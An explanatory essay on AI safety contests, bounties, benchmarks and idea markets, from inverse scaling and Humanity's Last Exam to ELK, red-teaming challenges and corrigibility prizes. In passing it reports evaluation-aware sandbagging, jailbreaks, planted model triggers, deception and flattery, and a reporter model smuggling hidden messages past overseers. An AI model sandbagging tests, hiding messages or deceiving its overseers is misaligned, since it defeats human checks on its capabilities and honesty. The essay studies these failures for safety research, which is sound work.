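GPT-4 got nearly every question right on the test about bets, where earlier models had scored worse as they got larger. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google tried all eleven winning tasks on PaLM, a family of models whose largest member was trained with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and fell throughout on four. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on those four.

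Wei and colleagues suggest that such a task contains an easier task that can lead a model to the wrong answer. Take the question "A beagle is not a type of ___", with the choices "dog" and "pigeon". A small model answers at random. A medium-sized model links beagles to dogs but doesn't account for the "not", so it picks "dog". A large model accounts for the "not" and picks "pigeon".

Simple arithmetic shows how this can bend a curve. Suppose a model understands the subject of a question with probability d and otherwise guesses between two answers. When it understands the subject, it notices the "not" with probability t. Its expected score is

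0.5 × (1 − d) + d × t.

| Model | d | t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 0 | 45% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Large | 1 | 0.9 | 90% |

Both abilities improve with every step, but the score falls before it rises. A straight line through the first two scores would predict a score below zero for the large model. A developer that tested the two abilities separately would have a better chance of predicting the recovery, although Wei and colleagues caution that the two tasks might interact.

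The recovery was often incomplete. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model at giving famous sayings a new ending.

Another task, more worrying for safety, asked models to copy text without following any instructions in it. Models got better at this up to a certain size and then got worse, apparently because they had become better at following instructions in general. A developer that had tested only its small models would have expected further improvement.

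Trend extrapolation can therefore get even the direction of a change wrong. The contest was designed to find odd cases, so its results cannot show how common such reversals are, and most benchmark scores rise steadily. The risk of such an error is greatest for behaviour that depends on two abilities with opposing effects, as resistance to harmful instructions may. When testing such behaviour, a developer should measure several sizes of model and repeat the test on partly trained versions of the largest one before relying on the trend.

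### Humanity's Last Exam

By late 2024, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, the test of exam questions that had surprised forecasters two years earlier. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, ran a contest to create a replacement. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects, from classical ballet to quantum mechanics.

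The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which may have mattered more to academics than the money. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed.

Before submitting a question, each contributor had to test it on several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that could happen by chance. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees.

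This filter also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 95. The filter passes 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so the share with errors rises from 5% to 21%.

The human review was too light to remove all the errors. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes. After publishing the questions, the organisers paid people to report errors and hired students to work through samples in full. They also removed questions that a web search could easily answer. Experts still disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the official answers in the public set.

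According to an outside analysis, about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. Phan and colleagues did their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions. Reviewers disputed 18% of the answers when several of them considered each question and its author could reply, but 25% when one reviewer's objection was enough to count an answer as disputed. Some of the disputed answers are probably right, because they come from contributors' unpublished laboratory experience. But if all of the disputed 15.4% were wrong, a perfect model would score only about 85%.

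### Where the scores stand

The first scores were low partly because the organisers had thrown out most questions that existing models could answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7%. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025.

| Date | Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% | Questions without images |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% | Full set |
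| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8%, or 64.7% with web search and other tools | Full set |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | Refined set of 1,000 questions |

The January figure in University of Sydney (2026) was the highest on the public leaderboard, so by that measure the organisers' date was slightly too early. This is a rare case of people expecting too much from AI, though the organisers gave no probability that could be scored for accuracy. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 53.1%, according to the score tracker AI Stats.

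The latest scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently. In October, it replaced the original exam in its index with the refined set, which the organisers had split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 64%. Both scored 78% on reasoning, but Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 58% on knowledge and GPT-6 Astra 50%. The overall average of about two-thirds therefore understates how close the models are to the maximum score on the reasoning half.

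Scores from different rows are hard to compare. Tool access alone raised Mythos Preview's score by eight points, and published questions can leak into training data or search results. According to hugobowne's summary in *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic dealt with searches by blocking sites known to discuss the exam, having another model read the transcripts, and marking an answer wrong if the tested model had looked it up. The exam's organisers also kept a private set of questions, which can show whether a model has merely learned the public ones.

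Google has since done the opposite and collected questions that people find easy. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar questions. Google launched the exam in November alongside a public contest on model reliability (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). A developer deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised may learn more from these lapses than from a slightly higher score on the hard exam.

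### OpenAI's contest on an open model

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, which anyone could download and run, and opened a $500,000 contest to find flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI invited researchers, developers and hobbyists, and that the model could run on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Entrants in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge had three weeks to submit up to five findings each, with experiments the judges could repeat and a written account of the method. Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that the flaws had to be "novel", so nobody could win by resubmitting a known one.

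OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 competing teams, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a German research centre whose team placed in the top 20. That team studied general weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning. Holistic AI, a company with one of the ten winning entries, concluded that developers need to control whole systems built around a model as well as the model itself. This may be right, but the company sells software for doing it and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

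ndurner received an honourable mention in the *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* for work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model performs worse, apparently because it recognises that it is being tested. Such a model's scores would make a capability threshold look further away than it is, and forecasts extrapolated from them would repeat the error.

There is little public evidence of what OpenAI changed as a result. It could not fix the copies of gpt-oss-20b that people had already downloaded, so the findings could mainly help it improve later models and warn people who used this one. A contest held before the release, with a smaller group under a confidentiality agreement, would have given OpenAI time to act on the findings.

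### Standing bounties

A bounty stays open and pays for each valid report. OpenAI's biology bounty rewards a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a whole set of dangerous questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned it into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. It may have raised the reward because such flaws had become harder to find, more worrying, or both. OpenAI may also pay smaller rewards for partial success.

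In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that are not ordinary security bugs. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reports rewards of up to $7,500 for flaws in products that act on a user's behalf. According to gend.co's *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, general methods of bypassing the content rules do not qualify unless they lead to real harm. For problems outside the listed categories, OpenAI looks for a direct path to harm and a specific fix. This favours reports engineers can act on, but may discourage people from reporting broad weaknesses that nobody yet knows how to fix.

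*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI's rule that a flaw must be reproducible at least half the time. An attacker can try again, so even a method that usually fails can do serious harm. OpenAI needs some reproducibility rule, because a model's answers vary and staff cannot investigate every oddity. It could instead rerun each reported method 50 times and pay according to the success rate and the harm.

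The post's author counts only six rewarded reports since July 2025, a period that seems to include a trial before the public launch. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. OpenAI's ordinary security bounty had rewarded 209 reports in about two years, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Narrow rules or poor publicity would also produce a low number. OpenAI could help outsiders tell these explanations apart by publishing how many reports it received, rejected and fixed.

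### Duplicates, tailored entries and short-lived findings

**Duplicate findings** can use up much of a contest's budget. In spring 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the company Gray Swan ran a month-long public contest to make AI agents misbehave. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per success. But the contest covered 22 models and 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, so there were at most 968 combinations of model and behaviour, with an average of at least 64 successes each.

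Repeated reports of the same flaw help measure how easily each model fails, but a developer looking for new flaws should not pay full price for them. It can pay the first person to report a flaw in full and give later finders a small reward if their reports clarify the cause. Gray Swan released its target behaviours in four waves. Releasing targets in stages also lets an organiser steer people away from problems that others have already found.

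Entrants also **fit their work to the judging rule**, sometimes without meaning to. The correct answer to every question in the Inverse Scaling Prize's logic task was "yes", so the falling scores could reflect a growing tendency to answer "no" as well as worse reasoning. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could keep adjusting a question until the few models used as a filter got it wrong. Private models help with both problems, and so does a panel that can reject entries that follow the rules but don't serve the contest's purpose. A contest at the hacker convention DEF CON used such a panel to assess reports of flaws in an openly available model, according to a competitor's account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

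The hardest problem to avoid is that **a failure found in one model may not occur in the next**. Most of the trends that won the Inverse Scaling Prize reversed with a larger model or a single example in the prompt. A developer can still get lasting value from an entry by adding it to the tests it runs on every new model, as OpenAI did with the question about bets. It can also ask its staff to predict, before each of those tests, which old failures will remain. The results arrive within weeks and show whether the staff understand why the failures happened.

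## Contests that look for solutions to safety problems

OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work best when a valid solution is easy to verify. Checking a mathematical proof is usually far easier than finding one, but judging a policy idea can be harder than coming up with it. Many proposals for safer AI are closer to the policy idea. A developer's staff can check a reported failure by running the same prompt again, but an expert has to work out whether a proposed way to make models honest would succeed, perhaps on models that do not exist yet.

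### How many entries are worth judging

Suppose the quality of entries is spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, n entries divide that range into n + 1 equal gaps, and the best entry is one gap below the top, at n/(n + 1). The table compares this with a contest in which one entry in 100 is a great idea and the rest are worthless.

| Entries | Average quality of the best entry, if quality is spread evenly | Chance of at least one great idea, if 1 in 100 is great | Judging time, at two hours each |
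|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 10% | 20 hours |
| 100 | 0.99 | 63% | 200 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | Over 99.9% | 2,000 hours |

If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, going from 10 entries to 100 takes ten times as much judging and improves the best entry by only about 0.08 on average. Suppose a perfect idea is worth $100,000 to the developer, and a judge costs $100 an hour and spends two hours on each entry. The extra 90 entries then add about $8,100 in value and cost $18,000 to judge.

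If great ideas are rare, and one is worth the same $100,000, the extra entries add about $54,000 in value at the same cost of $18,000. A developer should therefore invite a few entrants when any competent answer would do, and open the contest widely when it needs a breakthrough.

This calculation assumes that judges always recognise a great idea. Suppose instead that they recognise 80% of great ideas and mistake 5% of ordinary ones for great. Out of 100 entries, they will pick about six, and only 14% of their picks will be great. If a second judge with the same error rates independently reads those six, 72% of the entries that pass both readings will be great. The second reading takes only about 12 hours, but it lowers the chance that a great idea is picked from 80% to 64%.

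### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

The best-documented contest for safety ideas is one the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, ran in January and February 2022. It was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer.

ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault. An AI model predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and hack the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The model's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone, so ARC wants to train an add-on, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

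People can grade the reporter's answers only when they know the truth themselves, and in those cases two different reporters would get equally good grades. One, the "direct translator", reports what the model has worked out. The other, the "human simulator", gives the answer that a person looking at the camera picture would believe. They disagree only when the picture is misleading, which is when the developer most needs the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that nothing in such training favours the truth over what the questioner thinks is true. A developer faces the same problem when it asks a model whether its code contains a flaw that no reviewer can find.

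The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the contest as a kind of game. An entrant proposed a way to train the reporter, and ARC looked for a counterexample, meaning a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the training would still produce false answers. ARC published the counterexamples it already had, and a proposal won at least $5,000 if none of them worked against it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a promising idea that ARC had not considered, or for one that ARC needed a new idea to counter.

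Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator answers "yes" whether the diamond is safe or the camera is hacked, while the direct translator changes its answer. But a reporter could also vary its answers by picking at random from all the scenarios that fit the camera image. ARC had already published that counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.

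Sam Marks won a prize for a different idea, which was to penalise reporters whose answers jump after a tiny change. For example, a thief might raise a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. Almost nothing in the vault has changed since the ninth attempt, but the human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". ARC answered that the model might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" would then change the model's internal state only slightly but change the meaning greatly, so an honest reporter's answer would jump too.

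Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. The awards totalled $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal submitted.

The organisers were surprised by how many good entries they received, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would resemble each other. Sixteen of the winning people or teams had the same basic idea, which was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. (Its weakness is that the reporter could pass hidden messages to the second AI through its choice of words.)

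Judging was difficult even with a written list of counterexamples. Some proposals failed for reasons with the same structure as a listed counterexample but not technically identical to it, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to decide whether that counted. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. ARC expected that it had made mistakes but had no time to correct them. In the first half, which was much smaller, the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

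ARC has not named any winning proposal that it adopted, and ELK remains unsolved. The contest did better at another of its aims, teaching newcomers how ARC works. ARC offered to answer basic questions and comment on rough outlines. One winner, Jacob Hilton, later joined the committee for ARC's next large contest, though the prize may have had nothing to do with that.

### Letting a computer keep score

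For its 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose a problem that a computer could score. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* calls ARC's earlier prizes "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda" and says that researchers can now make progress on some of ARC's core problems by improving a well-defined score.

Entrants receive a neural network with random weights and have to predict its average output over random inputs. The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs. ARC hopes that entrants will find ways to calculate the answer from the weights instead. ARC eventually wants to know whether a capable AI system would ever undermine human control, and running the system on test cases might not reveal this if the system can recognise a test.

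AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says that a program measures each entry's error under a fixed limit on computation, then reruns the final entries on networks no entrant has seen. Because the scoring is automated, a thousand entries take hardly any more of the judges' time than ten.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that variations on sampling tended to do best under the first phase's scoring rule, though ARC had hoped for other methods. For the second phase, ARC made the networks wider and shallower, which should make methods based on the weights more competitive. AIcrowd also banned any calculation that its software could not count and cut each team's daily limit from 50 entries to 10.

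Of the second phase's $100,000, ARC set aside $80,000 for the best scores and $20,000 for the method it judged to have most improved its understanding. To award the $20,000, ARC planned to start with the write-ups from the highest scorers, according to Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*. A developer can also use an automatic score to decide which entries an expert reads. Entries closed on October 17, and the organisers have promised a report on the methods. Even if one method clearly won, researchers would still have the harder task of making it work on trained networks.

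Judges can also check software repairs automatically, by testing whether an attack still works after the repair and whether the program still runs. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the two-year AI Cyber Challenge for AI systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) reports that four of the systems were already available for anyone to use when DARPA announced the winners. DARPA and its health counterpart then added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built their technology into software for critical infrastructure, a step that most contests don't fund.

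Organisers can also set a problem whose answer they already know. OscarD describes a $50,000 contest by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which entrants had to find a trigger hidden in a model. The organisers had hidden it themselves, so they could check any answer immediately. But a method that finds a planted trigger may miss one that arose some other way.

When a good automatic test exists, a developer may not need a contest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents using Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents with human ideas did not improve the results. A contest would give people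 weeks instead of hours, so they might do better. Still, the case for paying outsiders is now stronger for problems without a good automatic test, where judging is hardest.

### Benchmarks, essays and finished research

A new test is easier to judge than a new theory, because the judges can run it on existing models. SafeBench, a contest for safety benchmarks run by the Center for AI Safety, attracted nearly 100 entries. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark measured safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to score.

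Cybench, the set of hacking tasks on which AI Digest's forecasters did worst, won a first prize. Anthropic and government institutes in the United States and Britain had already used it when the center announced the prizes in 2025. This is the clearest case of an AI developer using a winning entry, but the prize can't have caused use that came before it. The prize may have encouraged people to finish and publish similar work.

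OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge, in 2023, asked entrants to identify dangers rather than defences. They were to imagine that they had unrestricted access to OpenAI's models and wanted to cause a catastrophe in an unusual but plausible way. OpenAI received hundreds of entries and gave the ten best $25,000 each in credits for using its models. The winning ideas included disrupting flights, interfering with patients' medicine doses and setting off a financial crisis. The best entries demonstrated that part of the idea worked and explained why AI made the attack easier than existing tools did, which gave the judges something to check.

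Entrants thought alike here too, as about 70% stressed the danger that models would help people persuade or manipulate others. OpenAI said the contest had revealed new types of risk and would improve its testing, but did not identify a test or safeguard that came from a winning entry. OpenAI was already studying persuasion, and in 2025 it stopped rating models on that risk.

**Essay prizes** are harder still to judge. Open Philanthropy wanted arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 entries and six winners, who received $225,000 in total. One winning essay argued that financial markets did not expect such AI within 30 years. Another estimated a less than 1% chance that a model would, by default, only pretend to share its developer's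 aims.

Schukraft could easily imagine other judges reasonably choosing different winners. Before the deadline, he had said that he expected most entries to come from people who broadly shared the funder's worldview, which is a serious handicap for a contest meant to challenge it. Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge was the report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was not an entry, and gave the Forecasting Research Institute a separate $75,000 for it.

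Schukraft did not report any grant or estimate that changed because of a winning essay. An organiser could measure each entry's effect on the judges' estimates by having them write down their probabilities before and after reading it. But the organiser should not pay entrants according to the change, because a persuasive essay can move judges in the wrong direction.

Another way to make judging easier is to **pay for finished research**. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in prizes for work on AI systems that accept correction from people, after giving out $27,000 in July. The largest award was $14,000. Harms could read completed papers instead of guessing which plans would succeed, and nobody had to write a special entry. But he was the only judge, and prizes for finished work can encourage new research only if researchers expect more prizes. Harms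 therefore hopes to make them regular, predictable and large.

### Markets in employees' ideas

Some companies have let employees judge each other's proposals by trading shares in them. General Electric (GE) ran at least ten of these idea markets. *Examining Trader Behavior in Idea Markets* (Spears, LaComb and colleagues, 2009) describes the fourth, which one of GE's energy businesses held over three weeks in the summer of 2006.

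The business invited all 1,236 of its salaried employees, and 110 traded. The market opened with eight ideas for products and technologies. Employees proposed 54 more, and a review team accepted 32 of them. Each trader received $3,000 in play money, another $1,000 each week and 15 shares in every idea. The best traders won small prizes, and the idea with the highest final price received $50,000 in research funding.

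A share in a forecast pays out when the event happens, but it can take years to find out whether a product idea was good. GE therefore valued each share at its average trading price over the last five days, giving more weight to larger trades. If traders exchanged 100 shares at $40 and 300 at $60, each share was worth $55. GE withheld the exact closing date to discourage last-minute manipulation.

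Under this rule, traders profit by predicting each other, a flaw that Ford also introduced into its market in new car features. An engineer who thinks an idea deserves $80 but expects colleagues to value it at $30 will lose money if she buys at $50. *The Design of Idea Markets* (Ottaviani, 2009) calls this a pure "beauty contest", in which a fashionable idea can have a high price because everyone expects it to.

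Employees also traded shares in their own ideas. On average, they paid 17% more than the recent average price for these shares, compared with 7% more for shares in other people's ideas. For six of the ten top-ranked ideas, the proposer took part in more than 30% of the trading, and in one case 72%. Some proposers placed large orders to buy just below the current price and sell just above it, which kept the price steady. The four traders with the worst results had all proposed ideas. They may have been overconfident, but it also made sense to lose play money for a chance at $50,000.

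GE was nevertheless very pleased. Two ideas tied for first place at $98, one dollar below the maximum price. GE funded both and decided to seek patents on several others. This is better evidence that ideas were used than most prize contests have. Employees had mixed opinions of the ranking but rated the quality of the ideas highly. The market also compared well with suggestion boxes and brainstorming sessions.

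The market's ranking is harder to assess. In GE's first market, in 2005, 85 researchers produced 63 ideas, and managers ranked them separately. *GE's Imagination Markets* (LaComb, 2007) reports that the managers chose a different winner, though the two rankings did not differ significantly overall. Nobody knows whether the market's winner or the managers' was the better idea.

Ottaviani suggests tying the payout to some later measure of success, even a rough one, and barring people from trading in their own ideas. Spears and colleagues point out that the person who proposed an idea may know the most about it, and that friends could trade for them. Ottaviani also mentions a rival system in which the company seriously considers the ten highest-priced ideas instead of automatically funding the top one.

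An AI developer is better placed than GE to follow the advice about payouts, because it can test many safety ideas within weeks. For example, it could run small experiments on the five highest-priced proposals and five others chosen at random. Shares in those ten would pay according to how much each method reduced successful attacks on a model, and the organiser would cancel trades in the rest. Traders would then have a reason to predict the results of the experiments rather than how other traders will behave.

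### Prizes, grants and hiring

A developer that wants a solution can also give someone a grant or hire them.

| | Prize | Grant | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses if the work fails | The entrants | The funder | The developer |
| What the developer must know first | How to recognise a good result | Who is likely to produce one | Which skills it will need for years |
| Access to unreleased models | Rarely | Possible under an agreement | Usual |
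| Main drawback | Duplicated work | Payment even if nothing comes of it | Few people, and slow to arrange |

Prizes can buy work at a low hourly rate because the losers are unpaid. If 50 teams each spend 100 hours competing for $100,000, the organiser gets 5,000 hours of work at $20 an hour, but much of it goes into solving the same early problems 50 times. For a team whose time is worth $100 an hour, entering costs $10,000, so it makes financial sense only if the team has at least a 10% chance of winning. With 50 equal teams, the chance is 2%. A grant of $100,000 would buy 1,000 hours from one such team. The grant is the better choice if the developer can already name the likely winner, but not if it has no idea which of the 50 will succeed.

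OscarD adds that prizes discourage people from sharing early results and exclude researchers who can't afford to work unpaid. Smaller prizes for partial results, which winners would have to publish, would help with both problems. He is pessimistic about writing detailed technical criteria for solving alignment, but more hopeful about narrower tasks. One such task is to build a monitor from a weak model to catch a stronger model's harmful actions, with a minimum success rate and a fixed computing budget.

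Developers can also use contests to find people to hire. OpenAI said in advance that it would look for recruits among the best entrants to its misuse challenge. A reader named Austin commented on OscarD's essay that he is more sceptical of essay prizes than he used to be, but thinks prizes are very good at revealing talent. He also thinks that organisers overrate large sums and underrate approaching possible entrants and giving them quick feedback.

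ARC's $274,000 would have paid for about six and a half months of work by a researcher who costs $500,000 a year. That might have produced more progress on ELK than proposals that mostly repeated known ideas, but it would not have introduced as many new people to the problem. A developer that already has a strong candidate should probably hire that person, especially if the work requires secret information or will take years.

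A developer could also use these methods in sequence, for example by asking for two-page proposals, giving the ten most promising entrants grants to build and test their ideas, and hiring someone to put the best one into use. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, open until May 2027 for research on how AI systems treat one another, offers $20,000 for first place and follow-on funding. A developer running its own contest should reserve engineers' time as well as money, because a safeguard only helps once someone has built it into a model.
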